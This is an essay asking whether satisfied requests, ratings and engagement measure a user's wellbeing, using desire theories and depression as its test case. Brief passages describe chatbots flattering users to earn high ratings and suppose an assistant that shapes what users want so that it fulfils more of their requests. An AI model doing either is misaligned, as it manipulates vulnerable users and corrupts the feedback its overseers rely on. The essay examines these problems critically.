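# Whether satisfied requests and engagement measure a user's wellbeing, and the case of depression

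## The measures an assistant keeps, and what wellbeing and depression are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and carry out tasks at a user's request. The companies that run them judge each version partly by whether users get what they ask for, approve of the replies and come back, and they use some of that information in training. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them. These measures and wellbeing probably rise together much of the time, since people mostly ask for things that are of some use to them. Depression is a condition in which they could plausibly diverge, because it can make a person want less, and so ask for less, while still leaving them badly off. Being badly off here means that life is going worse than neutral, which is worse than merely disappointing.

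*Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (2017), an article by the philosopher Ian Tully, opens with the writer Andrew Solomon's description of a period of depression. Solomon had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel, but when his first one came out to good reviews, he felt nothing. Messages from friends tired him because each one meant a call to return, and lunch became a series of separate chores, from getting the food out to chewing it. Suppose someone in this state asks an assistant for a polite message to put off a friend, and then for something to eat that needs no cooking. Both answers arrive in seconds and are fine. The user gives one of them a thumbs-up and returns the next evening with another small request. All the company's figures for this user look good, but they could be the same for someone having a good week.

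### Three measures and how companies record them

Request fulfilment is the share of a user's requests that the assistant carries out as asked. It leaves out anything the user wanted but didn't ask for. Logs don't record this share directly, so engineers have to estimate it. For coding tasks, they can run the code automatically to check whether it works. For ordinary conversation, they can have a second model read the transcript and grade whether the reply did what the user wanted, or look for indirect signs of failure, such as a user rephrasing the same request. Because the measure is a share, a user who makes few requests can score higher than one who has had many more carried out. A user with four requests, all carried out, scores 100%, while a user with 200 requests, 180 of them carried out, scores 90%.

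A user rating is an explicit judgment of a reply or a conversation. Users often give one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button; sometimes the product shows two replies side by side and the user picks one. Users leave most replies unrated, so the ratings over-represent those who choose to respond. Ratings also come early; the user in the example rates the message to the friend before sending it, and long before knowing whether putting the friend off was a good idea.

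Engagement is how much a person uses the product, counted in minutes, messages, days active and return visits. Servers log all of this automatically for every user, so engagement is the easiest measure to collect and the most complete.

The measures can conflict with each other, even without considering wellbeing. A correct answer at the first attempt fulfils the request but produces less engagement than a string of near misses that keeps the user typing for half an hour. A user who asks for honest criticism and gets flattery may give a thumbs-up even though the request was not fulfilled.

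### From feedback to a training signal

The usual route from human verdicts to a trained assistant runs through a preference model, a second model whose only job is to score replies. People see a request *x* with two candidate replies, *a* and *b*, and choose the better one. Often these people are paid raters and had no stake in the request. The preference model assigns each reply a number, *r*(*x*, *a*) and *r*(*x*, *b*), and the standard assumption ties the gap between the numbers to the chance that a person picks *a*:

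P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)])

A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Engineers adjust the preference model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then use it to score the assistant's replies and train the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. In others, an AI system makes some of the choices by following written principles.

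Thumbs ratings can also be used in training. A company fits a model to predict whether a reply will get a thumbs-up and uses the prediction as a score. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used thumbs data from ChatGPT this way, as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. Engagement tends to be used less directly. A company gives two versions of the product to different groups of users, compares how much each group uses it, and weighs the result in deciding which version to release.

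The score *r* depends on the request and the reply, not on anything that happens afterwards. Wellbeing can influence this kind of training only to the extent that the person choosing already had it in mind.

### Three families of theory about wellbeing

Most philosophers who ask what makes a life go well for the person living it defend a view from one of three families. A good measure of wellbeing would have to pick up something different under each.

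According to hedonism, a person's wellbeing depends only on their pleasure and suffering. Possessions, friends and success matter only through the experiences they bring. A hedonist would say Solomon's trouble was how his days felt.

The desire theory holds that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, and ill-being in not getting it. In the simplest version, which Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, stronger desires count for more, and a desire is fulfilled as soon as what the person wants comes about, even if the person never learns of it. The theory's defenders have developed several more elaborate versions, some of which count only the desires a well-informed person would have.

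Objective theories say that at least some things are good or bad for people whatever their attitudes toward them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are the usual examples of such goods. On such a view, someone who has lost all interest in friends is still missing something by not having any.

Request fulfilment is only a rough measure of wellbeing under the desire theory, even though it looks like a direct application of it. Making a request takes a little energy and some hope that asking will help. People want many things they never ask a machine for, and much of what they do ask for matters to them only as a means to something else.

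Economics went through a similar substitution a century ago. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He needed something measurable, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly through money, by way of people's desires and aversions. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped that view and defined wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which had started as an indirect sign of it. A company that treats fulfilled requests as proof of benefit makes the same substitution, usually without arguing for it.

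### Depression and the two forms of anhedonia

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, lists nine symptoms of major depression:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in appetite or weight
- sleeping too little or too much
- visible agitation or slowing
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
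- trouble concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A diagnosis requires at least five of these symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with ordinary life, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or bipolar disorder.

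These rules admit 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Some people with depression are restless and full of unmet wants, while others are not especially sad but have stopped caring. The World Health Organization estimates that about 5.7% of adults worldwide have depression. In the United States, the main government survey for 2021 found that 8.3% of adults had had a major depressive episode during the past year.

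The symptom that matters most for an assistant's measures is the second on the list, which clinicians call anhedonia. The DSM describes it as "markedly diminished interest or pleasure in all, or almost all, activities". Tully follows the psychologists Michael Treadway and David Zald in separating the loss of interest from the loss of pleasure. People with motivational anhedonia feel little or no desire to do things they used to enjoy. People with consummatory anhedonia get little or no pleasure from a concert or a meal when they have one. Some people with depression have both kinds, and others have only the first. Those with only the first expect to get nothing out of an evening with friends, but enjoy it if somebody persuades them to go.

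A user with a deficit in wanting makes fewer requests of an assistant, while one with a deficit in enjoying keeps making requests but gets less enjoyment when they are fulfilled. The fulfilment rate need not fall in either case.

### The standard questionnaires

Researchers rarely have a clinician interview thousands of people, so most studies of chatbots and mental health rely on short questionnaires.

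| Questionnaire | What it asks | Range | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | How often each of nine depressive symptoms has bothered the person in the past two weeks, from 0 to 3 | 0–27, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe; 10 is the common screening threshold |
| PHQ-4 | Two items on depression and two on anxiety, scored the same way | 0–12, higher is worse | 3 mild, 6 moderate, 9 severe |
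| WHO-5 | How much of the past two weeks the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life, from 0 to 5 each, with the total multiplied by 4 | 0–100, higher is better | 50 or below suggests poor wellbeing and a check for depression; 28 or below makes depression likely |
| Life-satisfaction item | One question on how satisfied the person is with life overall | 0–10, higher is better | No clinical cut-off; British official statistics class 0–4 as low |

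A score above the PHQ-9 threshold is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis. In general samples, considerably more people score above the threshold than would be diagnosed in a clinical interview. The first PHQ-9 item covers "little interest or pleasure in doing things", which combines the two forms of anhedonia, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart needs a more specialised instrument.

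The instruments also match the theories of wellbeing to different degrees. The WHO-5 partly captures what a hedonist means by wellbeing, because most of its items are about how a person felt over the past two weeks. The life-satisfaction item records a person's own judgment of their life, which depression may influence. None of the four instruments identifies the point at which a life's wellbeing becomes negative. A PHQ-9 score of 22 is strong evidence that someone is badly off, but that inference depends on a judgment about how such symptoms affect a person's life.

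### How many people bring their distress to a chatbot

The best recent figures for US adults come from the Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support, which corresponds to more than 25 million US adults. According to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, that share is 20% among adults under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among those 65 and older.

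Other surveys give very different numbers. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects estimates of 24% to 47% for general adult samples, while Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports nearly 3% for adolescents in England. Much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted. Pew's one in ten is a share of all adults, half of whom never use chatbots. Among chatbot users, the share is about one in five, which is not far from the 29.3% in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*. That study surveyed 584 adults who already used generative AI, and it asked about coping advice as well as emotional support.

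The same study found that the share rose to 47.0% among users in severe distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports matching proportions from a paper in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, apparently the published version of the study.

Distress and this kind of use are associated in larger samples too. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports on 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel that is not nationally representative. About 35% used AI tools for mental-health support in a typical week. About a third of the whole sample scored 6 or more on the PHQ-4, which indicates moderate to severe symptoms. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, their odds of weekly use were 1.71 times those of the rest. Odds ratios sound larger than the corresponding differences in probability. Applied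 to the sample's raw proportions, this one implies weekly use by roughly 43% of the distressed group and 31% of the others, so about four in ten weekly users would be in the distressed group.

The association looks stronger among younger adults. Russell and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 27% had turned to a chatbot for help with psychological problems in the past month. 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the paper, gives this group's adjusted odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms as 2.29 times those of other respondents. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults in which those who asked AI tools health questions had 46% greater odds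 of screening positive for depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a smaller increase, 30%, in the odds of at least moderate depression among people who used generative AI daily for any purpose. Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of chatbots on mood from the tendency of unhappy people to seek them out. On either explanation, distressed people make up a large part of the users whose ratings and return visits a company counts.

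One survey also asked young people how helpful they found chatbots' advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Pediatrics* paper by Ryan McBain and colleagues, who surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million young people, and nearly equals the share who had received professional counselling. Almost two-thirds of those who had asked a chatbot had told nobody about it, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the advice.

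## Whether getting what one wants is what makes a life go well

Someone who infers from a fulfilled request or a thumbs-up that the user is doing well could be relying on either of two claims. The constitutive claim is that wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers. The evidential claim is that getting what one prefers is a sign of wellbeing, whatever wellbeing is.

### Constitutive and evidential claims

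The constitutive claim is a philosophical theory and has to hold without exception, so one clear case of a person who gets what they want and is in no way better off for it would refute the theory. If the claim were true, a complete record of what a person wanted, how strongly, and whether they got it would also be a record of their wellbeing, and no mood questionnaire could show the record to be wrong.

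Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute wellbeing. He understands a preference as economists do, as a person's overall ranking of the options, all things considered, including moral commitments. A woman who gives up her weekend to sit with a sick neighbour prefers to do so in this sense, even though her weekend may be worse for it.

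The evidential claim is weaker, and Hausman and McPherson (2009) use it in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* to give a partial defence of welfare economics, including cost-benefit analysis, which values a policy by what people would pay for it. They think economists can do this without a theory of wellbeing, as long as people's preferences are a reliable guide to what is good for them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, says this requires people to have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and choose for the sake of their own wellbeing. A smoker who knows the risks and smokes out of weakness of will fails the last condition, and so does a hungry person who gives a sandwich to a stranger.

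A metric based on the evidential claim can show that a user probably benefited in the kinds of situation where the three conditions usually hold, though other evidence can outweigh it. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) sees little reason to satisfy preferences where they are not good evidence of welfare.

It is hard to tell whether someone is a competent judge of their own good without some idea of what is good for them. Hausman relies on platitudes for this, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that the same platitudes support other measures just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and records of how people feel from moment to moment, and that these can conflict with preferences. In a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure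 lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients would therefore tend to prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if the pain eased gradually at the end. The evidential claim gives no reason to trust either the patients' preferences or the minute-by-minute record of their pain over the other.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the related point that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available. Suppose a user gives the assistant a thumbs-up and scores 18 on the PHQ-9. The claim that preferences are evidence of welfare doesn't favour the thumbs-up over the score, so the company would have to find out which measure it can trust in that user's circumstances.

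### The desire theory in detail

The constitutive claim still has defenders, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* is a recent example. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives an exact statement of a simple version. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, by an amount equal to the desire's strength, and every frustrated desire is bad by the same rule. A person's wellbeing over any stretch of life is the sum:

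wellbeing = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires)

Heathwood counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If someone wants to turn on the CD player only in order to hear a band, only hearing the band benefits them. The wanting and the getting must also overlap in time, so fame that arrives after a person has stopped wanting it satisfies no desire.

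The sum can rank users differently from request fulfilment, which is a share. In the earlier example, one user had four of four requests fulfilled and another had 180 of 200. If we assume, generously, that each request expresses a basic desire of strength 1, the first user's total is 4 and the second's is 180 − 20 = 160, although the first has the higher fulfilment rate. So even if the desire theory were true, the fulfilment rate would be the wrong measure for a company that wanted to apply it.

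Other versions change which desires count. Suppose a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries, so the pie would harm him. Because of such cases, many philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. James Griffin objected that a person might want caviar if he had a trained palate, but giving him caviar now would not benefit him. One could ask instead what his informed self would want for his actual self, but the informed self might despise the actual one and wish him ill. Heathwood notes that stipulating a benevolent informed self makes the account look circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the person, and the theory was meant to explain what is good for a person.

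Desires also change over time. Someone might want for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday, then dread it as the day approaches. It seems plausible that the earlier desire no longer counts. But if they would regret not jumping for years afterwards, perhaps that later wish to have jumped should count. The theory would then ignore desires about the future while counting desires about the past, an asymmetry that Heathwood finds surprising but possibly right. If it is right, a rating given within seconds of a reply leaves out later wishes that matter.

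Desire theorists also have to decide whether a person must know that they got what they wanted. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping strongly for a cure, and never learning that the cure came. It is odd to think that the cure made Parfit's own life go better. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats whether to include this kind of requirement as one of the most important choices a desire theorist has to make. Including it avoids the odd conclusion about the stranger, but it also implies that a spouse's affair does a person no harm if it never affects what they experience.

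### The case for the theory and for deferring to people's wants

An important argument for the desire theory is that what is good for a person can't be wholly alien to them. Peter Railton wrote that it would be an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage them. It is hard to believe that people benefit from things they don't care about and never will. Desiring something is the most obvious way of being engaged by it, which suggests that a person's good depends on their desires.

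The theory also explains much of what its rivals get right. Nearly everyone wants friends and knowledge, which may be why these look like objective goods. Many people would refuse to plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine for life, even though this imaginary device would give them any experiences they liked. Hedonists have trouble explaining why refusing isn't a mistake, while a desire theorist can say that people want to have real friends and do real things, which the machine doesn't provide.

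The theory appeals partly because it is anti-paternalist. The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. Plant illustrates the intuition behind it in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, although he ultimately rejects the view it supports. He describes a painter who is poor, often rejected and mostly miserable, and who would be happier as an accountant. The painter has thought about this and is sure that a life of painting is better. Telling the painter otherwise seems presumptuous.

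People might defer to the painter for different reasons, though, and not all of them concern wellbeing. They might think, with Harsanyi, that the painter's wants settle what is good for the painter. They might think that the painter knows more about the matter than anyone else, which is the evidential claim. Or they might think that adults are entitled to run their own lives even when they run them badly. Someone can accept this entitlement and still believe that the painter's life is going badly. Hersch similarly argues that respect for autonomy may be a reason to use preferences in policy, but that it doesn't make them a better measure of wellbeing. A company can likewise be right to carry out a request because the decision belongs to the user, even if it would be wrong to count the result as a benefit.

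### Desires that seem bad to satisfy

Critics of the desire theory have collected cases in which getting what one wants looks worthless or harmful. Heathwood answers many of them by distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good counting all its consequences. For example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Drinking will make him ill, and the illness will frustrate many of his other desires, so the simple theory agrees that drinking is bad for him overall. It also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself, and Heathwood thinks this is correct. In the few minutes before the illness begins, the man is better off than he would be if he were still thirsty.

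This reply works for the theory, but it does little to help anyone who measures satisfaction early. A company that marks a request as fulfilled when the answer arrives would record that the person got the drink, but not the illness that came later.

A harder case is the desire to be badly off. A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes a dull, exhausting job to punish himself, and it makes him miserable. Heathwood answers that boredom and exhaustion consist partly in frustrated desires, so the man has many frustrations and only one satisfaction, that of being badly off. The theory therefore correctly counts him as badly off on balance. But a very strong wish to be badly off leads to a paradox. Suppose he has two frustrated desires of strength 3, for a total of −6, and wants with strength 10 that his total be negative. If that wish is satisfied, his total rises to +4, so the wish isn't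 satisfied. Heathwood replies that similar paradoxes arise without the desire theory, for instance when someone wants their frustrations to outweigh their satisfactions. The paradox may not be a fault of the desire theory in particular, then, but it is still unclear how well off the man is. Excessive guilt is one of the DSM's symptoms of depression, so wishes of this kind may also matter outside philosophy.

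Adapted desires raise a different problem, one that can arise even if nothing goes wrong after the person gets what they want. A person who can't get much may learn to want little, and so get nearly everything they want. Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach aren't worth having. Amartya Sen's examples include a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, each of whom might report that life is going well. Martha Nussbaum developed the objection in her work on women's lives in poor countries, and concluded that a just society must consider what people are able to do and be, as well as what they say they want.

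The evidential claim can accommodate these cases. Hersch argues that in Sen's examples, platitudes about hunger and subjection show that the person is not a competent judge of how their life is going, so an observer can set their report aside. The constitutive claim can't be defended this way, and Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to accommodate the intuition that the adapted person is in an unfortunate state.

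A desire theorist can still count adaptation as a loss compared with a richer life. Weak desires add little to the sum, so a labourer who wants three small things and gets them has only a small positive total. In a richer life he might have wanted more, more strongly, and got it. But the theorist can't count him as badly off, because his total is above zero. If the richer life was never available, the theory may even imply that he did well to adapt. Heathwood makes the same point about tastes, saying that a person who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off liking background music.

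An observer should not assume that people adapt to every hardship. According to *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, hedonic adaptation covers several quite different processes, and researchers have long debated the strength of the evidence for it. Someone who reports being content may have adjusted their hopes, become used to a condition, or found that it was never as bad as others supposed. The share of requests fulfilled would look the same in all three cases, and it can also rise simply because a user has stopped asking for difficult things.

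### What a person pursues and what attracts them

Compulsive desires led Heathwood to revise the theory. In Parfit's example, someone is given a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and has no side effects. Each morning the person wakes with a strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once. This adds a satisfied desire every day, but hardly anyone would think the person's life had improved. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off, though he gets nothing out of it.

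In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) argues that the word "desire" covers two things. A behavioural desire is a disposition to try to get something. Its strength depends on which options the person would choose over others, and by definition anyone who does something voluntarily has a behavioural desire to do it. Genuine attraction is finding something appealing or being enthusiastic about it, and its strength is how appealing the person finds it. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from an acquaintance in a deep depression. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. He most wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, since he chose it, but in the sense of genuine attraction he didn't want to make it at all.

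Heathwood proposes that satisfying a desire adds to wellbeing only if the person is genuinely attracted to what they desire. On this view, the man with the radios gains nothing, and neither does the addict if the injection doesn't appeal to him. The view also explains why a month of giving up smoking can be a bad one. The smoker's strongest behavioural desire is always satisfied, because at every moment he chooses not to smoke, but he is attracted to smoking all month.

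One worry is that the proposal excludes too much. If a being that pursues goals competently but finds nothing appealing wins a game of chess, winning might still seem good for it. Heathwood thinks this is because we picture someone like Spock, the supposedly unemotional *Star Trek* character, who does care about things. On Heathwood's view, a being that didn't mind losing would gain nothing by winning. This reply is persuasive about chess, but perhaps less so about someone who has lost all enthusiasm and keeps going to work for their children's sake.

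A typed request records a behavioural desire, meaning that the user was disposed to ask for something at that moment. It shows little about how much the thing appealed to them, though the wording sometimes gives a hint, as when a user writes three excited paragraphs about a trip. Many requests are for tax forms, apologies and overdue emails, which people seldom find attractive. Fulfilling them may be very useful, since it frees time or prevents trouble later. But on Heathwood's version of the theory, the benefit lies in what the user then does with the time, which the log doesn't record.

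Economists prefer the behavioural sense largely because choices are observable, but Heathwood remarks that being easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true. Engagement data attract companies because they are also easy to observe, but inferring users' interests from them is a separate problem.

### Satisfied desires that make nobody happier

Another objection to the desire theory comes from psychologists' surveys, which indicate that people often get what they wanted and are no happier for it. If satisfying a desire always raises wellbeing, and if the surveys track wellbeing, then scores should rise when people get what they want. Often they don't, so wellbeing seems to be something other than the satisfaction of desires.

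The argument assumes that the surveys track wellbeing in the sense that matters, and a defender of the desire theory can question that by looking at what the scales measure. A scale of cheerfulness over the past two weeks doesn't count satisfied desires. When people rate their satisfaction with life, they are prompted to compare what they have with what they now want, and a person who gets a promotion may soon want the next one. Their score can stay flat because a new desire has replaced the satisfied one. This defence protects the desire theory from refutation by the surveys, but the same reasoning makes the surveys less useful for showing that satisfied requests do people good.

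Some desires disappoint when they are fulfilled. Henry Sidgwick compared them to Dead Sea apples, a fruit that looks delicious but turns to ashes in the mouth. *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment* reserves the term for fulfilled desires that leave a person with no feeling of satisfaction. Heathwood counts getting something as a benefit only if the person wants it at the time they have it. This rules out many Dead Sea apples, because the desire often vanishes as soon as its object arrives. Someone who orders a haircutting gadget after a night of infomercials may not want it by the time it is delivered. If they are still glad to have it, Heathwood insists "anti-paternalistically" that it does them good, however manipulative the advertising was.

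He also holds that a person who is genuinely attracted to something and believes they have it thereby takes pleasure in it. So on his view, if a satisfied desire brings no pleasure, the desire had faded, it was merely behavioural, or the person doesn't realise it was satisfied. This brings the desire theory closer to hedonism and makes it harder to apply to people whose capacity for pleasure is impaired. *A defence of the desire theory of well-being*, a doctoral thesis, defends desire theories against the objection from disappointment and the charge that they can't explain why severe depression is bad for people.

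### Life satisfaction as a kind of desire theory

Some philosophers think that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life overall, which is the judgment the life-satisfaction item measures. Plant argues that this is a version of the desire theory. Parfit had distinguished local desires, such as an addict's desire for this morning's injection, from global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. A theory that counts only global desires avoids implying that each injection makes the addict's life go better, since hardly anyone wants a life of addiction. Plant asks how people could judge their lives as a whole except by comparing them with how they want them to go. If that is how people judge, life satisfaction and the fulfilment of global desires are the same thing.

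The usual reply is that a desire can be fulfilled without the person knowing it, while satisfaction is a state of mind. Plant answers that both theories come in versions that require awareness and versions that don't. His case is fairly strong for the theories, but it doesn't resolve a problem with the survey question. Dan Haybron has pointed out that a person may be satisfied with a life they think is going badly, because it could be worse. Plant says we can drop the word "satisfied" from the theory and ask how well life is going. But the word is still in the standard survey question, so the problem remains for anyone who uses the scores.

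Plant has two objections of his own to the life satisfaction theory. It implies that people could make their lives perfect just by deciding that they were. It also implies that a dog, which presumably has no view of its life as a whole, has no wellbeing, so setting it on fire would not make it worse off. He still thinks life satisfaction is worth measuring, because asking people about it takes less than 30 seconds and people whose lives are going well by one theory's standard are usually doing well by the others'. For a company applying the desire theory, a user's answer would be more relevant than a count of fulfilled requests, because it at least concerns what the user wants overall.

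### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, and much of it relies on data about preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preferentist and identify four assumptions in it: that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their preferences added together.

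The assumption about how people act usually takes the form of an equation. The probability that someone makes choice *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[*U*(*c*)])

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two replies to choose from and β = 1, this becomes the formula by which a preference model scores replies, with the score playing the part of utility.

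The equation treats mistakes as random noise around a fixed set of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. The way a question is framed changes people's answers, losses weigh more than equal gains, and people misjudge small probabilities. Learning the mistakes along with the preferences is difficult because, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed, many combinations of the two fit a person's observed choices equally well, including one in which the person pursues the opposite of what they want. If a user asks for little, the log is therefore equally consistent with a person who wants little and one who wants a great deal but persistently fails to pursue it.

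Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that preferences are basic, arguing that people construct them, often on the spot, from reasons and values that may not be comparable on a single scale. Preferences also shift with context and over time, so it is unclear what it would mean to align a general assistant with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role as an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

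Later work has extended the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference, and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, considered whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, and the developers then reduced the feedback to a single reward. Such a reward would treat a deep moral commitment the same way as a liking for short paragraphs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that economists and philosophers have tried to improve preference data by correcting for bias or excluding choices made under addiction, but that each method needs ideas about what is good that the preferences themselves don't supply.

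*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises perhaps the most serious problem for a product that people use every day. If alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. This is a new form of the problem of adapted desires. An assistant that gradually taught people to ask only for what it does well would fulfil a larger share of their requests without serving them any better.

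Some critics would replace or supplement preferences with a different target. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want systems that actively support human flourishing, such as health, purpose, character and close relationships, as well as avoiding harm. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target altogether, arguing that human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. That argument mostly concerns collective outcomes, and a person's wants can be bad for society but still be a fair guide to that person's own good.

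The best argument for keeping preferences is that if every way of correcting people's wants needs an outside view of what is good, someone has to supply that view. In practice, it would be a company acting on behalf of hundreds of millions of strangers. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a system could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as benevolence. Many requests to an assistant also meet Hausman's conditions quite well. A user who wants a spreadsheet formula fixed generally knows the options and why a working formula would help, so the assistant does not need to consult a theory of flourishing first.

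Much of the criticism is also aimed at quick choices between replies. A company could instead ask users what they want from the coming year, or ask them a month later whether they are glad of the help they got. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar proposal, that users should choose the goals a system pursues for them. People who want an assistant that just follows instructions could have one, and others could pick one that holds them to longer-term aims. This keeps the user in charge and gives considered wishes more weight than passing ones. But choosing such a setting, like asking for anything, takes some energy and some hope that it will help. Users with little of either would probably keep the company's default.

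## The argument that desire theories cannot explain why depression is bad

A labourer who has learned to want little may be at peace with the result, so a desire theorist can say with some plausibility that he isn't badly off. It is much harder to say this of someone with severe depression. Yet desire theories seem to treat the two alike, because neither person has many desires left to frustrate. Tully and Spaid (2020) have each used this point to argue against desire theories. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

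1. Severe depression is a state of ill-being. The person's life is going badly, and not merely less well than it might.
2. According to desire theories, only frustrated desires make a life go badly.
3. In some cases, severe depression removes a person's desires without frustrating them.
4. Desire theories therefore imply that the people in these cases are not badly off. Since they are badly off, desire theories are wrong.

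Hardly anyone disputes that severe depression is bad. Tully allows that it can be useful, for instance by alerting someone that their life has gone wrong, but a useful state can still be terrible to be in. Even Mariqueo-Russell (2023), who opposes the argument, finds this premise "overwhelmingly intuitive" in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* and looks elsewhere for a mistake. The word "some" also matters because the desire theory has to hold without exception, so the argument would still work if most people with depression had many frustrated desires.

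Tully describes how depression could remove a desire through a loop between the two forms of anhedonia. Someone stops enjoying an activity, so they expect less from it and feel less drawn to it. After enough rounds, the thought of it no longer appeals to them at all. Some philosophers think desires are essentially dispositions to act, and others think they are essentially dispositions to feel pleasure. On either account the desire seems to be gone, because the person no longer pursues the activity and wouldn't enjoy it. Tully is less sure that people who have lost only their motivation have lost the desire, because if they still enjoy what they no longer pursue, perhaps they wanted it all along.

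### A person who wants nothing

The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps, described fellow prisoners who one day stopped getting up. They lay on their bunks and ignored roll call, work, meals and the washroom. Threats didn't frighten them, and they seemed to barely feel punishments. Tully calls this "complete conative collapse", meaning the loss of every desire.

Suppose a desire counts towards wellbeing only if the person actually has it, has it now, and wants something about the present. A prisoner with no desires then has no frustrated ones, so the theory gives no reason to call him badly off. It also implies that freeing him wouldn't benefit him and beating him wouldn't make him worse off. On this view, he no longer seems to be someone whose life can go well or badly. Tully finds these results absurd, which seems right.

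Many people think that the dead cannot be benefited or harmed, and some think the same of patients in a persistent vegetative state. But the dead arguably no longer exist, and those patients have no experiences. Frankl's prisoners were alive and aware of what was going on around them.

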